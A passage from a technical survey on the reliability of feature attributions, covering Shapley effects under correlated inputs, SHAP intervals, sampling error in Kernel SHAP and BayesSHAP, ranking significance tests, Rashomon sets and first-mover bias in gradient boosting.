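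For x₁ and x₂, these numbers lie exactly halfway between the first-order and total indices. An input adds its first-order index when it enters first and its total index when it enters last, and only those two cases matter here. With independent inputs, the Shapley effect always lies between the two indices, but Iooss and Prieur show that this can fail under correlation. Their model is x₁ + x₂·x₃, with all variances equal to 1. When x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.7, the first-order index of x₃ is 0.245, its total index is 0.255 and its Shapley effect is 0.291. An error bar drawn between the two indices would be very short and would not contain the Shapley effect.

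The conditional importance scores of the previous section are Shapley effects for a simple reason. They value a set of features S by how much it reduces the squared error of guessing the model's output. The best guess is the conditional mean E[f | x_S], so knowing S lowers the error from Var(f) to E[Var(f | x_S)], the variance that remains among people with the same values of S. The reduction is

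v(S) = Var(f) − E[Var(f | x_S)] = Var(E[f | x_S])

The second step uses the law of total variance, which splits a variance into the variance between groups and the average variance within them. The right-hand side is Owen's value function, so using it as v in the Shapley formula gives the same scores, apart from the division by Var(f).

The identity holds only if the target is the model's own output. Suppose the true outcome is x₁ plus noise, and the model predicts 2x₁. Without x₁, the best constant prediction has a squared error of 1 plus the noise variance. With x₁, the model overshoots by x₁, so its squared error is the same. x₁ therefore has an importance of 0 when error is measured against the outcome, even though its Shapley effect is 1 because it explains all the variance of the model's output.

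A feature's Shapley effect, before division by the output's variance, is the covariance between its local conditional attribution and the output. This follows because the covariance of E[f | x_S] with f equals the variance of E[f | x_S]. In the worked example, the local attribution of x₂ is 0.8x₂, and its covariance with 2x₁ + x₃ is 0.8 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.28, as before. The variance of that local attribution is 0.64. Many global charts summarise the size of local SHAP values, and these can therefore differ from a chart of Shapley effects even when both use the conditional definition.

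### Credit for unused inputs

The main objection to Shapley effects is that, like the conditional attributions discussed earlier, they can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) report in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* that sensitivity analysts call this Shapley's joke. Adding more copies of an input makes the problem worse. Cho and Joseph recount an example by Verdinelli and Wasserman in which all p inputs are perfectly correlated, so each gets 1/p. With a hundred copies, every bar in the chart shows 1%, and a reader could conclude that nothing matters.

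Owen and Prieur defend the equal split. In their most extreme example, f = 1,000,000·x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is always a million times x₂. Each input gets half the credit, which they find reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone. This suits a scientist, but an auditor still needs to know which inputs the model uses.

Herin and colleagues propose proportional marginal effects for the auditor's question. Their method still averages over orders of entry, but gives the orders unequal weights. Let w(S) be the total index of a set, the share of variance that remains when only the inputs outside S are known. The weight of an order is inversely proportional to the product of w over the growing sets in that order. With two inputs, the result is

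PME₁ = w({1,2}) × w({1}) / ( w({1}) + w({2}) )

so the inputs divide the variance in proportion to their total indices. In the worked example x₂ has a total index of 0 and therefore gets nothing. The effects are 0.8 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.2 for x₃. Herin and colleagues prove that inputs the model doesn't need always get zero and the others always get something, provided that no input is an exact function of the rest. The method also treats nearly unused inputs sensibly. Cho and Joseph take the model x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 0.20, and its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005.

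The method's weakness is that it depends on small differences when features are nearly collinear. In a linear model with two correlated inputs of equal variance, the total indices are proportional to the squared coefficients, whatever the correlation. So even at a correlation of 0.99, where the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ are nearly interchangeable, they get opposite scores, as they do under the marginal definition.

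Estimates are sensitive to sampling error for the same reason. For the model 2x₁ at a correlation of 0.99, the total indices of x₁ and x₂ before division are 0.08 and 0. If sampling error raises the index of x₂ to 0.04, x₂ gets a third of the credit. The same error changes its Shapley effect by only 0.02 out of a total of 4. If the correlation is exactly 1, both total indices are 0 and the method splits the credit evenly, so the score of x₂ jumps from 0 to half of the total.

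Cho and Joseph raise a related problem with real data, where estimated total indices are rarely exactly zero, even for useless inputs. Their remedy, PRIME, selects the inputs that matter and then computes proportional marginal effects for those alone. Its theory assumes a single smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as the full set. Two identical columns violate this assumption by giving two such sets, so PRIME does not solve the problem of near-copies.

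Herin and colleagues recommend reading Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects together. If an input has a positive Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero, the input is informative but the model doesn't use it.

### SHAP intervals for a region of distributions

All these measures require the distribution of the inputs. An analyst who doesn't know it can instead specify a set of possible distributions and report the lowest and highest attribution among them. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues do this in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* for models that accept or reject cases based on yes-or-no features. The analyst supplies a range for each feature's frequency, such as "between 30% and 45% of applicants have this warning sign", and together the ranges form a box of possible frequencies.

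One of their examples amounts to a rule that accepts anyone with at most one of three warning signs, x, y and z. For an applicant with none of them, the attribution of z is

⅙ · p_z · (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)

where each p is the frequency of a sign. If x and y each occur in half the population and z in three quarters, z gets 0.25 and the others 0.19. If z occurs in only a quarter, it gets 0.08 and the others 0.15. The absence of a common warning sign is more informative than the absence of a rare one, so the ranking reverses although the model and the applicant are the same.

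The formula is linear in each frequency separately, so its extremes over a box can be found by checking only the corners, where every frequency is at one end of its range. With eight features there are 256 corners, but with 30 there are over a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, for which a single SHAP value is quick to compute, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

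They tested the method on a decision tree for California house prices. To form the box, they drew five samples of the data and let each frequency vary within one standard deviation of the median estimate. For one of the cases they explained, the intervals for median income and closeness to the ocean overlapped with samples of 0.4% of the rows, but not with samples of 6.4%. Even with samples of 12.8%, the complete ranking depended on the choice of distribution for 10 of the 20 cases.

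The intervals for two features can overlap even when their order is certain. In the same study, the interval for the age of the housing overlapped with those for longitude, latitude and population, yet age ranked above all three at every corner. In the warning signs example, the attribution of z minus that of x simplifies to ½·p_y·(p_z − p_x), so z ranks higher whenever it is more common than x. If p_z lies between 0.5 and 0.6, p_x between 0.3 and 0.45, and p_y between 0.2 and 0.8, the intervals overlap widely (0.11 to 0.23 for z and 0.09 to 0.17 for x), but z always ranks higher. An analyst who cares about the order should compute the bounds of the difference.

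The interval is guaranteed to contain the true attribution only if the features are independent and the true frequencies lie in the box. The paper assumes independence because SHAP values become intractable to compute for very simple models under even mildly dependent distributions, but it acknowledges that there is no reason to expect the housing features to be independent.

With correlated features, the guarantee can fail completely. In the earlier example, two features are both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half, and the model is x₁·x₂. The frequencies are known to be exactly one half, so the box is a single point and the interval has no width. For a person with two 1s, the method gives each feature 0.375, but under the real distribution both the marginal and the conditional definition give 0.25. More data would only make the analyst more confident in 0.375, because a box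 of separate frequencies contains no information about how the features depend on each other.

### Intervals from disagreement among trees

A random forest can also provide intervals, because it averages many trees whose predictions can differ. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Shapley Value Estimates*, Napolitano and Cagliero build on interval Shapley values, a concept from game theory in which each set of players earns a range instead of a single amount. They form a 95% interval from the predictions of a forest's 100 trees and train a neural network to approximate that interval when some features are missing. Applying the ordinary Shapley formula to the midpoints gives the plotted bars.

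The whiskers are harder because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths ([4, 6] minus [1, 2] is [2, 5]), and the Shapley formula contains many subtractions. Both versions of the method therefore rescale the whiskers until their lengths add up to the width of the forest's prediction interval. One version gives longer whiskers to features whose sets had wider intervals, and the other divides the width equally. With equal division, if a forest predicts a risk between 0.6 and 0.8 from four features, every feature gets a whisker of ±0.025, so the whiskers don't show which attribution is least reliable.

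Napolitano and Cagliero suggest distrusting a feature when its interval is wide relative to its midpoint. With intervals of equal width, this rule only picks out the features with small attributions. The 95% level for the predictions also doesn't carry over to the attributions. The experiments use four datasets with four to nine features. They compare fast approximations with an exact calculation of the same intervals, but don't measure how often the intervals contain a true attribution.

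Correlated features reveal a more serious flaw. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical, and half the trees predict 2x₁ while the other half predict 2x₂. All trees make the same prediction for every person, so the prediction interval and the whiskers both have zero width. Yet the attributions to x₁ and x₂ differ as much as possible between the two halves.

*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) computes the attributions of individual trees, so it would detect this disagreement. It draws random sub-forests, favouring trees that predict well on rows they weren't trained on, and reports the range of attributions across the draws. It also uses belief functions from Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates conflicting evidence from missing evidence. Suppose 60% of the evidence indicates that a feature raises the risk and the other 40% is uninformative. The belief that it raises the risk is then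 0.6 and the plausibility is 1, and the gap of 0.4 measures ignorance. A single probability would require dividing that 40% between the feature raising the risk and not raising it.

This is an attractive idea for correlated features, but UbiQTree doesn't really carry it out. It sorts the trees' attributions into bins and takes the share of trees in each bin as evidence. Every tree gives one definite number, so none of the evidence is uninformative, and belief and plausibility both equal the share of trees, as in an ordinary histogram. The published formula also assigns evidence to combinations of bins, which counts the same trees repeatedly. With two bins, the total is 2 when it should be 1.

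In practice, the output is a percentile range whose width depends on α, which the analyst chooses. Under the paper's formula for the weighted average attribution, the variance across draws equals the variance between trees divided by α + 1. Raising α from 0.5, the value in one experiment, to 9 would make the range about 60% narrower without any new data.

Dubey and colleagues applied the method to three medical datasets. In a model of how long intensive-care patients stay in hospital, the most important features also had the most variable attributions. The correlation between importance and variability ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, depending on the length of stay. Their conclusion that the model is least reliable where it matters most is too strong, because a feature with attributions near zero in every tree has little room to vary. In their breast cancer data the correlation was 0.79, but the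 attributions of the three leading features kept the same sign in at least 96% of cases.

None of these experiments varied the correlation between features. With the identical features above, the range for each feature would run from 0 to 4 for a person with 4 units of credit to divide. That range would be an appropriate warning for a scientist, although it would omit models outside the forest, such as 100x₁ − 98x₂. An auditor of that particular forest doesn't need the warning, because the forest's attribution is the average over its trees, which is exactly 2 for each feature.

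### When a bound is more honest than a probability

A bound is the better choice when the analyst has no evidence for favouring one part of a range over another. In the worked example, suppose we know only that the correlation ρ between x₁ and x₂ is positive. The conditional importance of x₂ is 2ρ², so it lies between 0 and 2. Treating every value of ρ as equally likely gives an average importance of 0.67, while treating every value of ρ² as equally likely gives 1. The bounds are the same under either assumption, but the second average is 50% higher than the first, even though both assumptions are meant to express the same ignorance.

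When relevant data are available, the bound of 0 to 2 on the importance of x₂ is still correct, but it is much wider than necessary because it does not use the data. With 500 rows from a normal distribution and an estimated correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.016. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the importance of x₂ is then roughly 1.28 ± 0.1.

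Many real cases call for both error bars and bounds. A bank may have thousands of records from its current customers and none from a region it is about to enter. It can put ordinary error bars on the attributions for its current customers and use bounds for the new region. If its experts think the correlation there is between 0.7 and 0.9, the importance of x₂ lies between 0.98 and 1.62 and that of x₁ between 2.38 and 3.02. The two always add up to 4, so a chart should link the high end of one to the low end of the other. The chart should also state the assumed range of correlations, since the experts could halve the width of the interval by choosing a narrower range, without any new data.

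## Randomness in computing a single explanation

In the lender's model from the earlier example, income adds 6 points to the predicted risk if it enters before debts and 10 if it enters after, so its Shapley value is 8. Suppose a program estimates this value by tossing a coin 100 times to pick the order and averaging the results. If income goes first in 55 tosses, the program returns 7.8. If income goes first in 47 tosses in a second run, it returns 8.12. Both runs use the same model and applicant, and neither contains a mistake.

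With two features, the program could check both orders, but with many features it has to sample them. The resulting error, called Monte Carlo error, shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In the lender example, a single toss has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the average of n tosses has a standard error of 2/√n. That is 0.2 points after 100 tosses and 0.02 after 10,000, so each extra decimal place takes a hundred times as much computing.

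Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead of orders. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain, it looks for one coefficient per feature such that v(∅) plus the coefficients of the known features comes close to v(S). For d features, each subset S gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The coefficients must also add up to the total being divided. A regression on all the subsets gives the exact Shapley values, while a regression on a sample depends on which subsets came up. In the lender example, if a share p of the sampled subsets contains only income and the rest contain only debts, income's coefficient is 6p + 10(1 − p). It equals 8 only when p is exactly one half.

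This suggests an improvement that takes little extra computation, and Covert and Lee tested it. Whenever the program samples a subset, it also uses the complement, which contains all the other features. In the lender example, p is then always one half and the answer is always 8. On four real datasets, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about 9 on average. Covert and Lee also propose a rule that stops the sampling once the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions.

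LIME's attributions vary between runs for a similar reason. If the model is nonlinear, the slope of LIME's linear fit depends on which altered inputs it randomly draws.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned the regressions inside LIME and Kernel SHAP into Bayesian ones, so that a single run yields a credible interval for each attribution. An altered input is a list z of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature keeps the person's value and 0 means that it doesn't. The method assumes that the model's prediction for z is

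y = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + ε

where the φs are the attributions and ε is a normally distributed error with variance σ²/π(z). The weight π(z) is the only difference between the two versions. BayesLIME gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and BayesSHAP uses the Kernel SHAP weights above.

ε is the difference between the nonlinear prediction model and its linear approximation. It isn't noise in the usual sense, because the model always returns the same output for the same input.

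The prior says that the attributions are normal around zero and says almost nothing about σ². After N altered inputs, let Z be the matrix with one altered input per row, Y the list of predictions, Π the diagonal matrix of weights and I the identity matrix. Given σ², the attributions then follow a normal distribution with

mean = V ZᵀΠY

covariance = σ²V, where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

The posterior mean is the same estimate that LIME or Kernel SHAP would return in the paper's formulation, so the only change to the bar chart is the added whiskers. To compute them, the program repeatedly draws σ² from its posterior and then draws attributions given that value. With a large sample, the 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96·s·√Vⱼⱼ, where s² is approximately the weighted mean squared misfit.

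The same formulas predict how much more computing a target precision requires. If a coin flip decides whether each feature keeps its value, each column of Z has a variance of ¼, and the variance of an attribution is about 4s²/(π̄N), where π̄ is the average weight. Suppose the analyst has tried S altered inputs and wants an interval that extends w to either side. The number still to go is

G = 4s²·1.96² / (π̄w²) − S

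For example, with S = 200, s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, an interval of ±0.01 needs about 2,900 more inputs, and ±0.005 needs about 12,100. Slack and colleagues tried the formula on images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 altered inputs. The estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 across images even at the loosest precision, but the intervals were close to the requested widths.

Besides a small user study, the 2020 paper checked how often 95% intervals from 100 altered inputs contained the "true" attribution.

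| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest of 6,172 defendants) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applications) | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |

The coverage of BayesLIME's intervals was close to the stated level. BayesSHAP's intervals missed about twice as often as they should have on the two tabular datasets. In one test, a strong prior belief that the misfit is tiny lowered BayesLIME's coverage to 72%.

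The "true" attribution in these tests was the result of the same calculation with 10,000 altered inputs. The percentages therefore measure how well a short run predicts a long run on the same model.

### Certifying the order of the top features

Many readers of a bar chart only want to know which features rank highest. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides a test for this. The test needs an estimate and a standard error for each feature, and it assumes the estimates are independent and roughly normal.

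The leading feature may owe its place to luck in the sampling, so a fair test has to allow for the fact that the analyst picked it because it came first. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore ask how surprising its lead would be, given that it won, if some rival were really at least as important. When the runner-up is the most serious rival, the test reduces to checking whether

(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) > 1.96

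for an error rate of 5%, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard errors. If the leader passes against every rival, the second feature faces all those below it, and so on until a test fails. With probability at least 95%, every rank certified before that point is correct. A variant certifies only which features belong in the top five, say, and ignores their order.

The formula also shows that ranking two features takes many more draws when their attributions are close. In the lender example, income leads debts by 2 points, and a single draw for either feature has a standard deviation of 2. If each feature gets its own random orders, about 8 draws per feature should be enough. If the gap were 0.2 points, it would take about 770 per feature.

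An analyst can't simply keep sampling until the test passes, because each repetition is another chance to certify a wrong order. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two methods that address this problem. StableSHAP discards the draws for the two features it could not separate, estimates how many it needs, and draws new ones. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its draws but requires stronger evidence. At an error rate of 10%, the data must be at least eight times as likely under the observed order as under the alternative.

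The experiments used neural networks for five datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. When the test was applied to finished SHAP runs, the error rate never exceeded the chosen level, even for Kernel SHAP, whose estimates are not independent because they all come from the same subsets. StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP also stayed within their error limits on the inputs where they reliably reached a conclusion, but SPRT-SHAP almost never certified the order of the top five features within its sampling budget.

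For ordinary SHAP runs on German Credit, at an error rate of 5%, the test could not certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants.

### Separating the explanation from the training

Hwang and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement between runs comes from the explanation and how much from training. In one arm, they trained the model five times with different random seeds and kept the explanation settings fixed. In the other, they explained one trained model five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows. The five runs in each arm give ten pairs to compare for every person.

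Retraining the model generally caused more of the difference between runs on the small datasets, while computing the explanation caused more on the large ones. Hwang and colleagues show this with plots of the distances between runs, but they do not calculate what percentage of the variation comes from each source. The two sources are also not fully separated on German Credit, where the software's seed setting does not control which subsets Kernel SHAP samples.

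They give percentages for the explanation arm. The table shows results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly chosen background rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Not given |
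| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

How much two lists of attributions disagree depends heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues also computed the ordinary distance between the two lists and compared it with a random benchmark. By that measure, practically no pair disagreed by more than the benchmark. When several attributions are small and close together, tiny changes can reorder them.

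Alice, the rejected applicant from the earlier example, is an extreme case. The model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so the decision wasn't close. Yet across five runs, her number of existing credits ranked from 2nd to 11th, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. For the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four runs.

Using more background rows reduces this disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to zero once the program used all 313 training rows, because it could also check every subset of the eight features. The finding that the explanation matters more on large datasets therefore depends partly on using 100 rows, and an analyst who used more might find the opposite.

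Repeated runs can also agree on an inaccurate explanation. A popular shortcut uses K-means to replace the background rows with 100 cluster centres, and repeated runs then give nearly the same answer. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of these explanations had a different top three from the one computed with the full training data, compared with 6% of explanations that used 100 random rows. Error bars based on reruns would be very short for K-means and would usually miss the value computed with the full training data.

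### Two nearly identical features

Correlation between features does not widen any of these intervals in the way that matters to a scientist. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and a person has the value 3 for both. One training run produces the model 2x₁ and another produces 2x₂, and the two models predict almost equally well. Under the marginal definition, the only randomness left in Kernel SHAP comes from the average of the background rows, so the 95% intervals are as follows.

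| Background rows | Model 2x₁: x₁ | Model 2x₁: x₂ | Model 2x₂: x₁ | Model 2x₂: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 ± 0.39 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 4 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 ± 0.004 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 0.004 |

Every interval in the table is correct for its own model. With enough computation, the ranking test would certify, at any error rate, that x₁ ranks above x₂ for the first model and below it for the second. But a scientist who saw only the first model's intervals would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

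BayesLIME runs its regression on altered inputs, in which a separate coin flip switches each feature on or off, so the columns of Z are uncorrelated however closely the real features move together. In an ordinary regression on the real rows, a correlation of 0.99 between two features would multiply the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, making the standard errors about seven times as large. Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about BayesLIME's attributions goes to zero as the number of altered inputs grows.

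Switching to the conditional definition wouldn't change this. More draws from the estimated feature distribution would shrink the interval but would not correct errors in that distribution.

Slack and colleagues give an example from COMPAS that a reader could easily misinterpret. With 100 altered inputs, the features' intervals overlap, so it is unclear which feature matters most for one defendant's prediction. With 2,000, being female clearly ranks first. The extra inputs establish which feature matters most in a linear approximation of this classifier near this defendant. They provide no new evidence about who gets rearrested, because they only add more predictions from the same model.

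It is usually better to remove this error with more computing than to draw it. An analyst can sample until the error bars would be too short to see, for instance with Covert and Lee's 1% rule, and draw error bars only for uncertainty that more computing can't reduce. If the model is too slow to sample that much, the caption should say that the error bars show the range expected from repeated runs on this one model.

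## Equally accurate models that credit different features

Sampling more subsets or background rows can make one model's attributions more precise, but it gives no information about other models that predict equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between such models making different predictions for the same person and making the same prediction while relying on different features.

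### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The Rashomon set takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. To define one, an analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model f in the class that satisfies

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε

where the loss measures prediction error. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. Other researchers use the model that fits the data best.

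Correlation enlarges this set. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, the features and the noise all have variance 1, and the class contains every linear model in x₁ and x₂. The best model, x₁ + x₂, has a mean squared error of 1. If we accept errors up to 1.05, the coefficient of x₁ can lie anywhere within √(0.05 / (1 − ρ²)) of 1, where ρ is the correlation. The last column of the table gives the permutation importance of x₁ across these models, measured as the increase in squared error.

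| Correlation | Coefficient of x₁ | Permutation importance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 1.36 to 2.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 to 1.51 | 0.55 to 4.35 |
| 0.99 | −0.59 to 2.59 | about 0 to 13.2 |

Fisher and colleagues call such a range "model class reliance", although they express importance as a ratio. It runs from the lowest to the highest importance that any model in the Rashomon set gives the feature. If the upper end is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every accurate model in the class relies heavily on it. At a correlation of 0.99, the range supports neither conclusion.

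They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The model is proprietary, so they fitted a flexible class of models to its scores and computed how much an accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

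Model class reliance is not a confidence interval. The analyst chooses the tolerance, and in the example, quadrupling it doubles the width of the range of coefficients. With a fixed tolerance, the range in the table would stay the same even with unlimited data.

### Importance clouds and the Rashomon Importance Distribution

Showing a separate range for each feature can suggest combinations of importances that no accurate model has. At a correlation of 0.99, for example, no accurate model gives both x₁ and x₂ an importance of 0 or both an importance of 13. To avoid this, Dong and Rudin's *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) represents each accurate model as a point whose coordinates are the importances of all the features. The points form a cloud, which they project onto two features at a time for display. In the example, the points with a high importance for x₁ have a low importance for x₂.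 Ning, Ong and colleagues built a version for Shapley values in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021), which also pools the scores across models.

A cloud depends on which model classes the analyst includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a cloud made only of sparse decision trees with one that includes several model classes. For one feature, most of the trees had a scaled importance near 0 or near 1, while many models in the broader cloud had values between 0.25 and 0.6. An analyst who looked only at trees would have seen sharp disagreement about the feature and missed the intermediate values.

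The set of accurate models also changes with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 rows 500 times, and the number of decision trees in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than ten thousand across resamples. For one feature, model class reliance ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a tree can be accurate without the feature, while the second suggests that every accurate tree relies on it.

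Their remedy is to average over the resamples. For each bootstrap dataset, they find the whole Rashomon set and record the share of its models in which feature j has an importance of at most k. The average of these shares is the Rashomon Importance Distribution:

RIDⱼ(k) = average over bootstrap datasets of [ models with importance of j ≤ k / all models in the Rashomon set ]

Evaluating this at every k gives a full distribution, from which an analyst can read a median or a range. In four simulations, the ranges computed from one training dataset contained 95% of the importances that the true equation had in 500 new datasets. Every competing method missed at least one feature almost completely. Each simulation used a single training dataset, so the 95% does not measure coverage over repeated studies. None of the simulations included strongly correlated features.

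Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. That figure is the average share of accurate trees that give the gene positive importance, and it can mislead when genes are nearly identical. Suppose two genes are identical, and half of the accurate trees use only the first while the other half use only the second. Each gene then has a 50% probability of positive importance, although every accurate tree needs the information they share.

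These methods work best when software can list or describe the whole Rashomon set. In 2023, Donnelly and colleagues could do this for sparse decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) still describes a complete listing as generally intractable. For larger models, analysts usually retrain several times and compare the results, which covers only the part of the set that the training software tends to reach.

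### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model from a long sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that this gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the software happens to split on first.

They illustrate the idea with a simplified form of boosting that uses one feature per step. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The first step uses x₁ and removes a fraction η of its signal, which leaves (1 − η)x₁ plus noise. At the next step, the gain is (1 − η)² from x₁ and 0.81(1 − η)² from x₂, so the model uses x₁ again.

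In this example x₁ deserves the credit anyway. If both features contribute equally, the same calculation favours the feature that has not been used yet, so the model alternates between them and they share the credit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the bias in real software to threshold splits, deeper trees and the random exclusion of features from individual trees, which together let a small early lead grow.

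The case for first-mover bias therefore rests on experiments. In a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9, the leading feature's share of the credit grew as the authors added trees to a single model. The share stayed flat when they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees. This is good evidence that training the trees in sequence matters. One model with about 15,000 trees gave the least repeatable rankings of any method, but this is weaker evidence because that model did worst even with uncorrelated features and predicted less accurately than the ordinary tuned model.

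*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three authors, predicts how large the advantage should be. It assumes that once the first feature is in the model, the other is useful only for the share of its variance that the first can't predict, 1 − ρ². The first feature then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other and, if credit is proportional to splits, the same multiple of the credit. A computer-checked proof confirms that the ratio follows from these assumptions, but whether real trees satisfy them has to be tested. The paper also counts splits in models built with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

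| Ratio of splits | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratios range from 1.3 to 2.5. For trees with a single split, most of the gap arises because one split at the middle of a normal variable captures only 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. Replacing ρ² with 0.6ρ² in the formula gives 1.95, close to the measured 1.99. No such correction works for trees of depth 10, whose ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3. SHAP values are also only roughly proportional to split counts. The formula is therefore a poor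 guide to how unevenly a real model divides the credit.

### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

When the lasso keeps only one member of a correlated group, the credit ratio is infinite. *The Attribution Impossibility* claims that this happens at any positive correlation, which is too strong. If two features with a correlation of 0.3 contribute equally, a lasso with a light penalty keeps both.

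Random forests behave differently because they train each tree separately, so an early split in one tree has no effect on the next. If two features are interchangeable and each tree picks one at random, a forest of 1,000 trees will use each feature in 500 trees, give or take 16. The ratio of their credit approaches 1 as the forest grows.

Neural networks start from random weights, and different starting weights can lead them to credit features differently. The researchers trained 20 small networks on a breast cancer dataset of 569 tumours and 30 measurements. The order was unstable, meaning that it reversed more than 10% of the time, for 87% of feature pairs, compared with 37% for XGBoost. As a control, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different background rows, and only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining.

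They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify the sentiment of sentences. They ranked words by the model's attention weights, and the order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs. They describe this result as preliminary, and attention weights are not SHAP values.

### How often retraining reverses the order

The flip rate measures how often retraining reverses the order of two features, but researchers use the term for two different comparisons. One compares a single retrained model with the more common order, and the other compares two retrained models with each other. If x₁ ranks above x₂ in 90% of retrained models, the first rate is 10% and the second is 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Both rates reach their maximum of 50% when each order is equally common.

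High correlation alone doesn't cause flips. In the breast cancer data, the measurements worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate was 48%, close to the maximum under either definition. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their flip rate was 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no correlated pair was unstable.

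Flips can matter to individuals. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, five income features, such as salary and bonus, had a correlation of 0.7. Across 25 trained models, the main reason for refusal varied for 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants.

Retraining with new seeds can also make an explanation look more certain than it is. Without random sampling of rows and columns, the seed has no effect on XGBoost, so 50 runs gave identical rankings. When each model was instead trained on a different 80% of the rows, 45 of the 435 feature pairs in the breast cancer data were unstable.

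### The survey of 77 datasets

The survey mentioned earlier covered 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. It trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the seed, and computed each feature's average absolute SHAP value on up to 500 fixed rows. It counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) contradicted the more common ranking of the two features.

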